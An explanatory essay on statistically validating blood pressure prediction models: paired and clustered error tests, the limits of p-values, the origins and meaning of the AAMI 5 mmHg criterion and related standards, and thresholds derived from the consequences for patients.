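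Paired tests compare two models on the same patients. Both models tend to make large errors on the same difficult patients, and a paired test removes this shared variation. Suppose two models have RMSEs of 10 and 12 mmHg on the same 60 patients, and their squared errors have a correlation of 0.8. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.43 to 0.66 mmHg and the p-value from 0.16 to 0.002. Cederkvist, Aastveit and Næs (2006) compared several such tests by resampling errors from real datasets. They concluded that a two-way analysis of variance on the absolute errors was the most suitable. For two models, this is the same as a paired t-test.

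Training the same model again from a different random start gives slightly different errors. The tests above leave out this variation, but *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) allows for it when comparing two models by the difference in their log RMSE on each protein, averaged over proteins. As a check, the researchers split five training runs of one model into two groups and compared them as if they were different models. None of the comparisons showed a difference.

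Internal and external samples are not paired, because each patient was at only one hospital. A paired test on the two lists of errors would match patients only by their order in the file. Pairing is useful for other comparisons, such as the original model against a refitted one at the new hospital. Fearn's warning about test data applies to that comparison. The patients must not be the ones researchers used for refitting, or the refitted model will have an unfair advantage.

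### Repeated readings from the same patient

All these calculations treat the errors as independent. In intensive care they rarely are, because a monitor can record a patient's blood pressure every minute. If the model's prediction is far off for one reading, it is probably far off for the next one too.

The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the variance of an estimate. For m readings from each patient, it is:

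design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the squared errors of two readings from the same patient, because RMSE is calculated from squared errors. It is lower than the correlation between the errors themselves. For normal errors with a mean of zero, ρ is the square of that correlation, so a correlation of about 0.7 between the errors gives a ρ of about 0.5.

Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would be equally informative. Suppose the 50,000 readings at each hospital in the example above came from 500 patients with 100 readings each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the effective sample size is 50,000/50.5, or about 990. The standard error of the difference grows from 0.045 to 0.32 mmHg. The rise of 0.2 mmHg now has a z of 0.6 and a p-value of 0.53, so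 it is no longer statistically significant. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the p-value would be 0.07, which is still not significant.

Taking more readings from the same patients helps very little. With 500 patients and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000, however many readings each patient has. A validation paper that gives the number of readings but not the number of patients therefore omits the more important figure.

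The simplest remedy is to bootstrap whole patients, so that all of a patient's readings enter or leave the sample together. This also works when some patients have many more readings than others. Weather forecasters have a similar problem because errors on neighbouring dates resemble each other. *GraphCast* (2022) corrects for this in the t-test it uses to compare the RMSE of a machine-learning weather model with that of an established system.

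Patients at the same hospital also have things in common, and a study with one new hospital can't estimate how much hospitals vary. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 1,897 of whom had the condition. The ratio of expected to observed cases averaged 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. If all the patients had come from one uniform population, an interval based on 1,897 cases would have been roughly 0.98 to 1.06. The actual interval is much wider because the ratio varied between studies. A very small p-value from one pair of hospitals is evidence about those two hospitals, but it provides almost no information about how the model would perform at a third.

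### A permutation test that mistook case mix for failure

In *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation*, Wang and Lee (2015) proposed a single test of whether a model can be used in a new population. Researchers first calculate the model's c statistic at external validation. They then shuffle patients at random between the development and validation datasets, build a new model on the shuffled development set, and calculate its c statistic on the shuffled validation set. They repeat the shuffling and rebuilding hundreds of times. The p-value is the proportion of the shuffled c statistics that are lower than the one from the actual external validation. If it is below 0.05, Wang and Lee would conclude that the populations differ and that the model may need updating before use.

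Their simulations show how sample size affects whether the test detects a drop in performance. In one set, the c statistic was between 0.11 and 0.12 lower in the new population at every sample size. The test detected this difference 45% of the time with 60 patients in each dataset and 90% of the time with 200.

Nieboer and colleagues tried this test in the simulations described earlier. When the model was correct and the new patients were merely more alike, the p-value was below 0.05 in 18% of simulations with 40 patients in each dataset, 25% with 100 and 39% with 200, so more data made the wrong conclusion more common. When a wider case mix hid a real fault, the p-value was below 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of simulations, less than the 5% or so expected when there is no difference at all.

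The brain injury data gave similar results. The permutation test's p-value was 0.00 in the study where the model came close to its benchmark (0.68 against 0.69) and 0.90 in the one where it fell well short (0.72 against 0.77).

Wang and Lee's null hypothesis is that the populations are the same, which was false in both simulations. But a difference between populations does not by itself mean that the model needs updating. A test for a change in RMSE has the same weakness. If the new hospital has more patients in shock, a correct model will have a higher RMSE there, and a large enough sample will make the rise statistically significant.

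### Small validation studies

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, measured how much chance alone can distort the results of a validation. They used British general practice records of more than two million people and six published models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes. They treated each model's performance in the full dataset as its true performance. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events (people who developed the disease), and calculated the performance in every sample.

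With few events, the results varied widely, even though the model and the population stayed the same. At 100 events, more than 80% of samples gave a c statistic within 5% of the true value. For a c statistic of 0.79, that margin is 0.04, about the size of the average drop at new hospitals in the review of intensive care models by Rockenschaub and colleagues. Other measures needed more data. Even samples with 1,000 events did not fully show one model's overestimation at high risks.

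Collins, Ogundimu and Altman recommend that a validation include at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. For the cardiovascular model QRISK2, 100 events in men meant a sample of 1,853. Published validations are often much smaller. They cite a validation of a model for deaths after chest surgery, which had 155 patients and eight deaths and reported a c statistic of 0.95 (interval 0.91 to 0.99). Another had a single event and reported a c statistic of 1.00 (interval 1.00 to 1.00). Intervals from samples this small can be badly wrong. In the resampling study, intervals for the c statistic became reliable only at around 200 events.

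They also argue that validation is mainly meant to estimate performance accurately and need not include a hypothesis test. For a drop in performance, I would go further and say that a test result from a small sample, significant or not, is not much use without the interval.

### Very large samples

Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They built a model to identify people with diabetes from eight facts that need no blood test, using 15,685 participants in an American health survey that includes physical examinations. They tested it on 1,285,783 participants in a telephone survey. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of people with the disease whom a model flags against the share of people without it whom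 it flags, at every possible cut-off. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC equals the c statistic.

The AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717, with a p-value below 0.001. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the standard error of the difference was about 0.004, so a fall of 0.013, a sixth of the actual size, would also have given a p-value below 0.001. Readers can therefore learn little about the size of a difference from such a p-value. In the same paper's comparison of the two surveys' participants, the proportion who had ever smoked was 40.2% in one survey and 37.9% in the other, and the proportion who were physically active was 25.4% and 75.8%. Both differences have a p-value below 0.001.

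The p-value also doesn't show why performance fell. The examination survey identified diabetes from laboratory tests as well as people's own reports, while the telephone survey used only reports and so missed undiagnosed cases. The large gap in physical activity probably comes from different ways of asking about it, as Pall and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from differences in measurement.

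Another of their p-values looks like a mistake. They report an AUC of 0.723 for men (interval 0.721 to 0.725) and 0.712 for women (0.710 to 0.714), and conclude from a p-value of 0.142 that the difference is not significant. But the intervals don't overlap. If the intervals are right, the difference is more than seven standard errors and the p-value should be tiny. Either the intervals or the p-value must be wrong, and a reader who saw only the p-value couldn't know that.

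Statisticians have complained about such uses of p-values for decades. In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement with six principles, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, stress that nothing in it was new. The principle most relevant to a drop in performance is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Because p-values also depend on sample size, a tiny effect can have a small p-value in a large enough sample, and a large effect can have a large p-value in a small one.

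Other principles in the statement also apply. Researchers should not base a decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They should report all the analyses they ran. This matters in validation because they can easily calculate three error measures for two kinds of blood pressure in ten subgroups, then write about the most striking result. A large p-value is also not evidence that the null hypothesis is true.

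*Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on information systems research, looked at papers with very large samples, often well over 10,000 observations. Many of them used only a low p-value and the direction of the effect to support their hypotheses. The economist Aris Spanos argues that demanding smaller p-values from larger samples only eases the problem. He proposes keeping the test and then working out how large an effect the data support. In the example with 50,000 independent readings, if the true rise were only 0.1 mmHg, an observed rise smaller than 0.2 would have occurred about 99% of the time. The data are therefore good evidence for a rise of more than 0.1 mmHg. If the true rise were 0.3, the figure would be about 1%, so there is no good evidence for a rise of more than 0.3. A confidence interval leads to much the same conclusion with less effort.

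### The case for testing

Wasserstein (2019) and his co-authors went further in an editorial that recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". Karen Kafadar, president of the American Statistical Association (ASA), then set up a task force, partly because people might mistake the editorial for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values and significance tests as important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. It says they assess an effect relative to sampling variation, and not necessarily its practical significance. It also accepts that thresholds are helpful when someone has to act, if they reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

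Sampling variation can make a model look worse at a new hospital even when its true performance is unchanged. Suppose a model has a true RMSE of 10 mmHg at both hospitals, and researchers test it on 60 patients at each. The observed RMSE will be at least 1 mmHg higher at the new hospital in about 22% of such studies, and at least 2 mmHg higher in about 6%. A hospital that doesn't allow for chance could reject a good model, or spend months rebuilding it, because of an unlucky sample.

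False alarms become more likely when a hospital checks a model repeatedly. Pall and colleagues recommend evaluating a model every quarter. If the hospital tests 60 patients each time and reacts to any apparent rise of 1 mmHg, it can expect about one false alarm a year from a model whose performance has not changed. A significance test would make false alarms less frequent but would not eliminate them. With a 5% cut-off and 12 independent checks over three years, the chance of at least one significant result is still 46%.

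I think the task force is right that testing is useful here, and the editorial is right that the word "significant" does a lot of harm. Much of that harm comes from reading a non-significant result as reassurance. When the RMSE rises from 10 to 12 mmHg in 60 patients, the test result is a good reason not to announce that the model has failed. But the true rise could be almost 5 mmHg, so the hospital can't call the model safe on this result and needs more patients to find out.

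## Where the 5 mmHg limit comes from and what it limits

The 5 mmHg threshold that researchers often use for blood pressure models comes from the AAMI criterion for measuring devices, where it limits only the mean error. The committee that set the criterion chose 5 mmHg largely because trained staff with stethoscopes could measure blood pressure about that accurately.

### From the 1987 device standard to the international one

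The AAMI's committees of health professionals and manufacturers write voluntary standards for medical devices. The association published its first protocol for testing blood pressure monitors in 1987. The British Hypertension Society (BHS) followed with a similar one, and German, European and international bodies later added their own, according to the *Lancet Commission on Hypertension Group position statement on the global improvement of accuracy standards*. In *Key Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies*, Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues call the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg the "classic" AAMI criterion and cite the 1987 protocol for them.

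Few centres wanted to run these tests. The European Society of Hypertension (2002) complained that the tests had become very costly and hard to staff because they needed so many people with such a wide range of blood pressures. The society then wrote its own protocol. In 2016 it joined the AAMI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to agree on a single procedure. The three organizations published its principles in 2018 to replace all the earlier protocols. The full standard, ISO 81060-2, keeps the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg and adds a stricter rule from the AAMI's 2002 edition.

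### The committee's reasons for choosing 5 mmHg

In an annex to that edition, AAMI's *Manual, electronic, or automated sphygmomanometers* (2002), the committee gives its reasons for the 5 mmHg limit. (A sphygmomanometer measures blood pressure with a cuff.) The committee took the limit, "generally speaking", from published data on the accuracy that highly trained technicians could obtain with manual instruments (1960 to 1964) and from published comparisons of measurement techniques (1979 to 1981). In the foreword, the committee describes its aim as setting "performance levels that can be reasonably achieved at this time."

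The committee debated how to evaluate automatic monitors more intensively than anything else in the standard. It asked, among other things, how much error to tolerate, given medical needs and the available technology. The committee had five studies comparing automatic or semi-automatic instruments with a trained observer, with average differences ranging from 0.8 to 5.8 mmHg for systolic pressure and from 0.2 to 3.3 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading). A limit of 5 mmHg would therefore exclude at least one systolic result but no diastolic ones.

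The committee therefore set the limit by judgement, informed by how accurately people and machines could measure blood pressure at the time. It did not derive the limit from the number of patients whom a 5 mmHg error would put on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

The 5 mmHg limit is even more clearly a judgement when the comparison is with an arterial line, a catheter in the artery that measures pressure directly. Models for intensive care often treat arterial readings as the true values. In the studies the committee reviewed, the average difference between cuff and arterial readings of systolic pressure ranged from 0.8 to 13.4 mmHg. The committee expected agreement within 5 mmHg to be much harder to achieve against an arterial line, but judged that users needed the same agreement to trust an instrument.

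### The people and readings in the test

The limits apply to the results of a specific test. In its current version, researchers recruit at least 85 people and collect at least 255 paired readings, three from each person. Two trained observers listen through a shared stethoscope as the cuff deflates. Neither can see the other's reading or the device's, and the average of their two readings serves as the true value.

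The observers and the device take turns measuring blood pressure on the same arm, with a minute between readings. Researchers compare each device reading with the average of the observers' readings just before and after it, to account for slow drift in the person's blood pressure during the session.

To qualify for the study, the observers must agree within 5 mmHg on at least 45 of 50 practice readings and within 10 mmHg on at least 48. During the study, researchers discard and repeat any reading on which the observers differ by more than 4 mmHg.

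The rules on participants matter most to anyone borrowing the limit. At least 5% of the systolic readings must be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 5% must be 160 or higher, and at least 20% must be 140 or higher, so a device can't pass by working only at normal pressures. But researchers exclude anyone who has an irregular heart rhythm or whose systolic pressure varies by more than 12 mmHg among the observers' four readings. Many intensive care patients would be excluded under these rules, so the task is harder for a model tested on them than for a monitor tested on people sitting quietly.

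The 2002 edition allowed a smaller study when the reference was an arterial line, because arterial readings are difficult and expensive to obtain. It required at least 15 people and recommended ten or more readings from each. The committee knew that the smaller sample weakened the evidence. With 15 people and an SD of error of 8 mmHg, an observed mean error of 5 mmHg is compatible with a true mean error anywhere from 1 to 9 mmHg.

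### An error of at most 10 mmHg in 85% of people

In the same annex, the committee wrote: "More important than the mean error is the error made on individual patients." Fixed limits of 5 and 8 mmHg control those errors poorly. With an SD of 7 mmHg, more patients have large errors when the mean error is 5 mmHg than when it is zero.

The 2002 edition therefore added a second requirement, which can be called the per-person rule. Researchers average each person's three errors, and a tolerable error is an average of 10 mmHg or less in either direction. A device passes if the estimated probability of a tolerable error is at least 85%. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, this probability is:

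P(tolerable error) = Φ((10 − mean error) / SD) − Φ((−10 − mean error) / SD)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the SD is that of the per-person averages.

If the mean error is zero, the 15% of people with larger errors split evenly, with 7.5% above +10 mmHg and 7.5% below −10 mmHg. A normal variable has a 7.5% chance of being more than 1.44 SDs above its mean. So 10 mmHg must be at least 1.44 SDs, and the largest permissible SD is 10 / 1.44, or 6.95 mmHg before rounding.

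If the mean error is +5 mmHg, the upper limit is only 5 mmHg away and the lower limit is 15 mmHg away. Nearly all the intolerable errors are then too high. With an SD of 4.81 mmHg, the upper limit is 1.04 SDs from the mean, which leaves 14.9% of people above it. The lower limit is 3.12 SDs away, which leaves about 0.1% below. Together they make up the 15%. (Stergiou and colleagues give 4.79 mmHg, a trivial difference.)

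The table shows the limits from the 2002 edition, with the RMSE that each combination implies:

| Mean error (mmHg) | Largest SD of per-person errors (mmHg) | RMSE at the limit (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| ±1 | 6.87 | 6.94 |
| ±2 | 6.65 | 6.94 |
| ±3 | 6.25 | 6.93 |
| ±4 | 5.64 | 6.91 |
| ±5 | 4.81 | 6.94 |

The RMSE barely changes, so the per-person rule is almost the same as limiting the RMSE of the per-person averages to about 6.9 mmHg, on top of the 5 mmHg limit on mean error. An RMSE limit based on this standard should therefore start from 6.9 mmHg rather than 5.

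The tolerable error of 10 mmHg and its required probability of 85% are also choices. *Credence of device acceptability* (Lowe, Yu and Chandel, 2025) describes both as decided by the standard's writers. Limits such as 6.95 look exact, but they are calculated from these two choices using the normal distribution.

The sample size also limits what a pass can show. The committee calculated that a probability estimated from n people has a standard error of at most 1/√(2π(n − 1)). For 85 people this is 0.044, and multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% margin of about 7 percentage points. A device with an estimated probability of 85% could therefore have a true probability of 78%.

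The rule still separates good devices from bad ones fairly well. A device with no bias and a true SD of 6 mmHg has a 98% chance of passing. The chance drops to 45% at an SD of 7 mmHg, where the true probability of a tolerable error is almost exactly 85%, and to 4% at 8 mmHg.

### Errors that stay with the patient

Averaging each person's errors matters because some errors disappear in the average and others don't. Suppose a device's errors have two independent parts, one that stays the same for a given person and one that varies from reading to reading. The variances of the two parts add, and averaging three readings divides only the second variance by three. Here are two invented devices:

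| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the error that stays with the person (mmHg) | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| SD of the error that varies between readings (mmHg) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| SD of single readings (mmHg) | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| SD of per-person averages (mmHg) | 6.1 | 7.6 |

With a mean error of zero, both devices meet the AAMI criterion, but only device 1 meets the per-person rule. A doctor using device 1 can reduce the error by taking more readings. With device 2, the same patients would get wrong readings every time.

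The evidential regression model described earlier met the AAMI criterion with an SD of 7.058 mmHg, which is above the per-person limit of about 6.95 mmHg at its mean error. If the reported SD is for single readings, whether the model would meet the per-person limit depends on how much of its error averages out within each patient.

A monitor that passes can still be badly wrong for many people. Grim and Grim (2016) warned that, under the validation criteria then in use, more than half of patients could have an average error above 5 mmHg and more than one in four could have an average error above 10. If a device has a mean error of 5 mmHg and an SD of 8, the worst that the AAMI criterion allows, and its errors are normally distributed, about 61% of them exceed 5 mmHg and 30% exceed 10. The per-person rule should keep the share above 10 mmHg closer to 15%, but about half of the errors could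 still exceed 5 mmHg.

### Grades based on the size of individual errors

Other standards measure the size of errors directly. *Beyond the Cuff*, a review of cuffless monitoring, describes the BHS protocol, which grades devices by the percentage of readings within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg of the reference. A device must meet all three percentages to earn a grade. The 2014 edition of IEEE 1708, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for wearable cuffless devices, grades them by mean absolute difference, which is the same as MAE.

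| Grade | BHS: readings within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg | IEEE 1708: mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least 60%, 85% and 95% | 5 mmHg or less |
| B | At least 50%, 75% and 90% | Above 5, up to 6 mmHg |
| C | At least 40%, 65% and 85% | Above 6, up to 7 mmHg |
| D | Worse than C | Above 7 mmHg |

For normally distributed errors on single readings, these grades can be compared with the AAMI criterion:

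| Mean error and SD (mmHg) | Within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg | MAE (mmHg) | BHS grade | IEEE grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6.95 | 53%, 85%, 97% | 5.5 | B | B |
| 0 and 8 | 47%, 79%, 94% | 6.4 | C | C |
| 5 and 8 | 39%, 70%, 89% | 7.6 | D | D |

All three sets of errors meet the AAMI criterion, but the last set would get the lowest grade under both of the other standards. "Accurate to within 5 mmHg" would poorly describe a device that only just met the criterion.

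### 5 mmHg as a limit on MAE, RMSE or a rise in RMSE

Mean error and MAE are easy to confuse here because the AAMI criterion and the IEEE grades both use the number 5, the first for mean error and the second for MAE. The AAMI standard's "mean difference" of ±5 mmHg or less is the mean of the signed differences, though a reader could take it to be their average size. An unbiased device with an SD of 8 mmHg has a mean error of zero and an MAE of 6.4 mmHg.

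An MAE of 5 mmHg or less doesn't guarantee that a model meets the AAMI criterion, either. Suppose nine predictions in ten are wrong by 2.5 mmHg and the tenth is wrong by 27.5, with errors in each direction equally common. The MAE is 5.0 mmHg, which would earn an IEEE grade of A. But the occasional error of 27.5 mmHg, which is the kind a doctor would worry about, raises the SD to 9.0, so the model fails the AAMI criterion.

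Applying the 5 mmHg limit to RMSE makes the test much stricter. A model with an RMSE of 5 mmHg must have a mean error and an SD of no more than 5 mmHg each, because their squares add up to 25. The AAMI criterion allows a mean error of 5 mmHg and an SD of 8 mmHg, which give an RMSE of √(5² + 8²), or 9.4 mmHg. A model with an RMSE of 7 mmHg and little bias would pass the AAMI criterion, so it would be wrong to reject it for exceeding "the AAMI limit of 5 mmHg".

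Azam and Singh used 5 mmHg as a margin for a rise in RMSE, which makes the test much weaker. Suppose an unbiased model just meets the per-person rule at its original hospital, with an RMSE of 6.9 mmHg. If the RMSE rises by 5 mmHg at a new hospital, to 11.9, the share of patients with a tolerable error falls from 85% to 60%, and the model no longer meets the standard that supposedly justified the margin. The AAMI criterion also doesn't limit change, so a model's mean error could go from −5 mmHg at one hospital to +5 at another, a shift of 10 mmHg, and meet the limit at both.

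The committee misworded its own rule in the annex to the AAMI standard. One sentence gives the probability of "erring by 10 mmHg" as at least 85%, but it should say "by 10 mmHg or less". Without "or less", a device that passes seems to be off by 10 mmHg most of the time.

### Passing without measuring anything

A model that predicts the same average blood pressure for everyone has a mean error near zero if that average is right for the group. Whether it passes then depends on its SD of error, which equals the SD of the patients' blood pressures. Lowe and colleagues use a mean of 130 mmHg and an SD of 20 mmHg to represent the range of systolic pressures that the standard requires. In such a group, the model's SD of error would be 20 mmHg and it would fail badly.

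Many studies test models on a narrower group. If 85 healthy volunteers have systolic pressures with an SD of 6.5 mmHg, a model that predicts their average for everyone has a mean error of zero and an error SD of 6.5 mmHg. If each volunteer's pressure stays steady during the test, this model meets both the AAMI criterion and the per-person rule, even though its R-squared is zero.

Many cuffless devices, such as watches with light sensors, are calibrated to each patient with a cuff reading and then estimate changes from it. Such a device can meet the AAMI criterion and have a high R-squared even if it has measured nothing since calibration. Suppose it just repeats the cuff reading without using its sensor. Its error is then the change in the patient's pressure since calibration. If these changes average zero and have an SD of 6 mmHg, the device meets the AAMI criterion. In a group with an outcome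 SD of 20 mmHg, its R-squared is 1 − 36/400, or 0.91.

The standard cuff test makes this especially easy because it excludes people whose blood pressure varies much during the session. A prediction model that uses the patient's last recorded blood pressure as an input can also do well by staying close to that value. Stergiou and colleagues say that the international standard is not appropriate for validating continuous cuffless monitors, which would need other procedures.

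The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the calibration problem in a draft guidance document issued on 23 January 2026. FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026) recommends up to three tests, depending on how the device works:

- The static test checks accuracy soon after setup.
- The stability test checks whether accuracy lasts as long as the label promises. For a device labelled as accurate for 28 days, researchers would test it around day 14 and again on day 28.
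- The change test checks accuracy after blood pressure has moved away from its starting value. At least 30% of the readings should follow large increases and at least 30% should follow large decreases, where "large" means at least 15 mmHg for systolic pressure and 10 mmHg for diastolic.

A device that repeats its calibration value would fail the change test. If 30% of systolic readings were 15 mmHg above the starting value, 30% were 15 mmHg below it and the rest were unchanged, the device's errors would have an SD of 11.6 mmHg. The FDA recommends judging the change test only on people whose pressure changed enough, which would raise the SD further. The mean error could still be zero, so the device could meet the 5 mmHg limit despite this problem.

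The draft keeps the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg (with the SD strictly below 8) and the per-person rule, and applies them separately to each test and each intended patient population. Manufacturers should not pool results across tests, because good results just after setup could hide poor ones after a change in pressure. The FDA recommends comparing devices that measure continuously with an arterial line.

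The FDA draws on IEEE 1708 for parts of the study design, such as the age range of participants, but rejects the 2014 edition's acceptance criteria. It does not believe the relevant clause justifies them statistically, and recommends the ISO criteria instead. At least one of the ISO criteria, the per-person rule, is based on a calculation, which starts from a judgement about how much error is tolerable. In late August 2026 the FDA's website still listed the guidance as a draft, not for implementation.

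### The case for borrowing the limit

*Recommendations for evaluating photoplethysmography-based algorithms for blood pressure assessment* notes that researchers have applied the cuff standard to cuffless models in several studies. (Photoplethysmography uses light to detect changes in blood volume under the skin.) The AAMI criterion is useful here because it is public and its limits were set before anyone saw a particular model's results. A research group that picks its own limit afterwards can easily find one that its model meets. A common rule also lets readers compare models from different groups.

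These advantages depend on using the whole rule. Two papers that report "meeting the 5 mmHg standard" are not comparable if one uses the mean error and the other uses MAE, or if one tested patients in intensive care and the other tested healthy students. A useful report would give the mean error and SD for both single readings and per-person averages, the number of people, and the spread of their blood pressures. For a calibrated device, it would also give the time since calibration and the results of simply repeating the calibration value.

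In the introduction to the 2002 edition of its standard, the AAMI warned that a standard addresses general risks and conditions that may not be relevant to a specific situation, and that it should never replace responsible decision-making. A hospital could reasonably use the criterion as a first check on a model's level of error, then consider whether its own patients need a stricter one.

Lowe and colleagues developed a way to apply the standard to studies that don't follow its full protocol. They fit a straight line to show how the device's error varies with blood pressure. They then apply that line, and the scatter around it, to the range of pressures the standard requires, and calculate the share of errors within 10 mmHg. Their "credence of device acceptability" is the level of confidence that this share is at least as high as a compliant device would be expected to achieve, given the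 study's size and design.

They applied the method to ten published studies that had measured participants directly. A wrist monitor tested under the ISO standard had a credence above 99% for both systolic and diastolic pressure. An early cuffless device, which estimated blood pressure from the time a pulse takes to travel through the arteries, had a lower credence for systolic pressure. Its mean error was closer to zero than the wrist monitor's, and at face value both devices met the ISO criteria. But the cuffless device's errors varied more, and the researchers had tested it on fewer people with a narrower range of blood pressures.

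## Setting a threshold from the consequences for patients

Instead of borrowing a limit from a device standard, researchers can ask what a wrong value would lead a doctor to do, and how much harm would follow. Laboratory scientists have a version of this for medical tests. Smith, Messenger and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the laboratory*, describe performance goals that researchers derive from the expected effect of measurement error on patients' outcomes, usually with simulations. For a prediction model, the method has four steps:

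1. Name the decision that the prediction informs, such as starting a drug when systolic pressure is 130 mmHg or higher.
2. Work out how often errors of a given size would change that decision.
3. Attach a harm to each kind of wrong decision.
4. Find the size of error at which the harm becomes unacceptable.

The result is an acceptance limit. The difference between this limit and the model's error at its original hospital is the largest rise in error that would still leave the model usable, and a hospital can use this as its margin.

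### The chance of crossing a treatment line

Suppose a patient's true systolic pressure is 125 mmHg and treatment starts at 130. The patient gets unnecessary treatment if the prediction is at least 5 mmHg too high. For normally distributed errors, the chance of this is:

P(wrongly treated) = 1 − Φ((130 − 125 − mean error) / SD of error)

With no bias and an SD of 6 mmHg, the line is 0.83 SDs away and the chance is 20%. With an SD of 8 it is 27%. A bias of +5 mmHg puts the average prediction exactly on the line, so the chance is 50% whatever the SD. The table adds a second patient, whose true pressure is 135 and who does need treatment:

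| Mean error and SD (mmHg) | RMSE (mmHg) | True value 125: wrongly treated | True value 135: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 and 8 | 8.0 | 27% | 27% |
| +5 and 6 | 7.8 | 50% | 5% |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same RMSE, but the biased one leads to far more overtreatment and far fewer missed cases. A limit on RMSE can't distinguish between them, so a threshold derived from a treatment decision should limit the mean error and the SD separately.

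Averaging repeated predictions reduces random error but does not remove bias. Guidelines recommend diagnosing high blood pressure from the average of readings on at least two occasions, according to *Evidence-Based, Streamlined Approach to Measure Blood Pressure in Primary Care Settings* (Foti, Moran and colleagues, 2026). If a doctor averages two predictions whose errors are independent, the SD of the error falls from 6 to 4.2 mmHg, and the first patient's chance of unnecessary treatment falls from 20% to 12%. With a bias of +5 mmHg, that chance stays at 50% even after averaging.

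The limit on a model's error depends on what chance of wrong treatment a hospital will accept. If the hospital accepts a 25% chance of wrongly treating a patient at 125 mmHg, the errors of an unbiased model can have an SD of up to 7.4 mmHg. A bias of +2 mmHg lowers that limit to 4.4 mmHg. If the hospital accepts only a 10% chance, the limit is 3.9 mmHg even without bias.

These limits depend heavily on choosing a patient at 125. A patient at 129 has a 31% chance of crossing the threshold of 130 even if the SD is only 2 mmHg, and no realistic model could do much better. But a wrong decision matters least near the threshold, because patients at 129 and 131 have nearly the same risk of a stroke or heart attack. The calculation should therefore cover the whole range of patients.

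### Errors across a population

In the 2017–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, trained physicians measured blood pressure with a standard protocol. Researchers took the data on 5,176 American adults and recalculated who would have high blood pressure, defined as at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 diastolic, if the readings had been wrong. They first shifted every reading by 5 mmHg systolic and 3.5 diastolic:

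| Readings | High blood pressure, adults not taking drugs for it | High blood pressure, adults taking them |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 32.0% | 60.6% |
| Too high by 5 and 3.5 mmHg | 44.4% | 71.8% |
| Too low by 5 and 3.5 mmHg | 21.9% | 48.4% |

Adding random errors with an SD of 15 mmHg systolic and 7 mmHg diastolic changed the classification of 21.4% of the adults not taking drugs and 20.5% of those taking them. An SD of 15 mmHg is nearly twice what the AAMI criterion allows, so a device with errors this variable would fail. A device with a systolic bias of 5 mmHg could pass, even though shifts of that size would give about one in eight unmedicated adults a diagnosis they shouldn't have.

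*Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence* (Leung, Hiremath and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar calculation for Canada, with a cut-off of 140/90 mmHg for most people and 130/80 for those with diabetes. Systolic and diastolic readings that were both 5 mmHg too high raised the share of adults classified as having hypertension from 23.8% to 28.8%. Readings 10 mmHg too high raised it to 37.4%, adding almost 3.5 million people.

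Readings that were too low barely changed the Canadian total. This isn't reassuring, because the study counted anyone already taking blood pressure drugs as having hypertension, whatever their reading, and nearly 80% of people with hypertension were taking them. A low reading could still lead a doctor not to increase a patient's dose, but the study couldn't count those cases. The American researchers looked at medicated adults separately and found a large effect in both directions.

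A 2002 report from the US National Institutes of Health, quoted in *Blood Pressure Measurement Biases in Clinical Settings, Alabama, 2010–2011*, estimated that readings 5 mmHg too high would wrongly label 27 million Americans as having hypertension, at a cost of $27 billion a year if each person's treatment cost $1,000. Readings 5 mmHg too low would miss 21 million people who did have hypertension. The quoted passage gives no cost for the missed cases, which include the people who might have a preventable stroke.

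### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of mistake on one scale. A true positive is a patient who needs treatment and gets it, and a false positive is one who gets it without needing it. For n patients:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of having the condition at which treatment is worthwhile. It depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with unnecessary treatment. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, p is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains. Each false positive then offsets a quarter of the benefit of a true positive.

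The threshold can also come from a treatment's known benefits and harms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worthwhile only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

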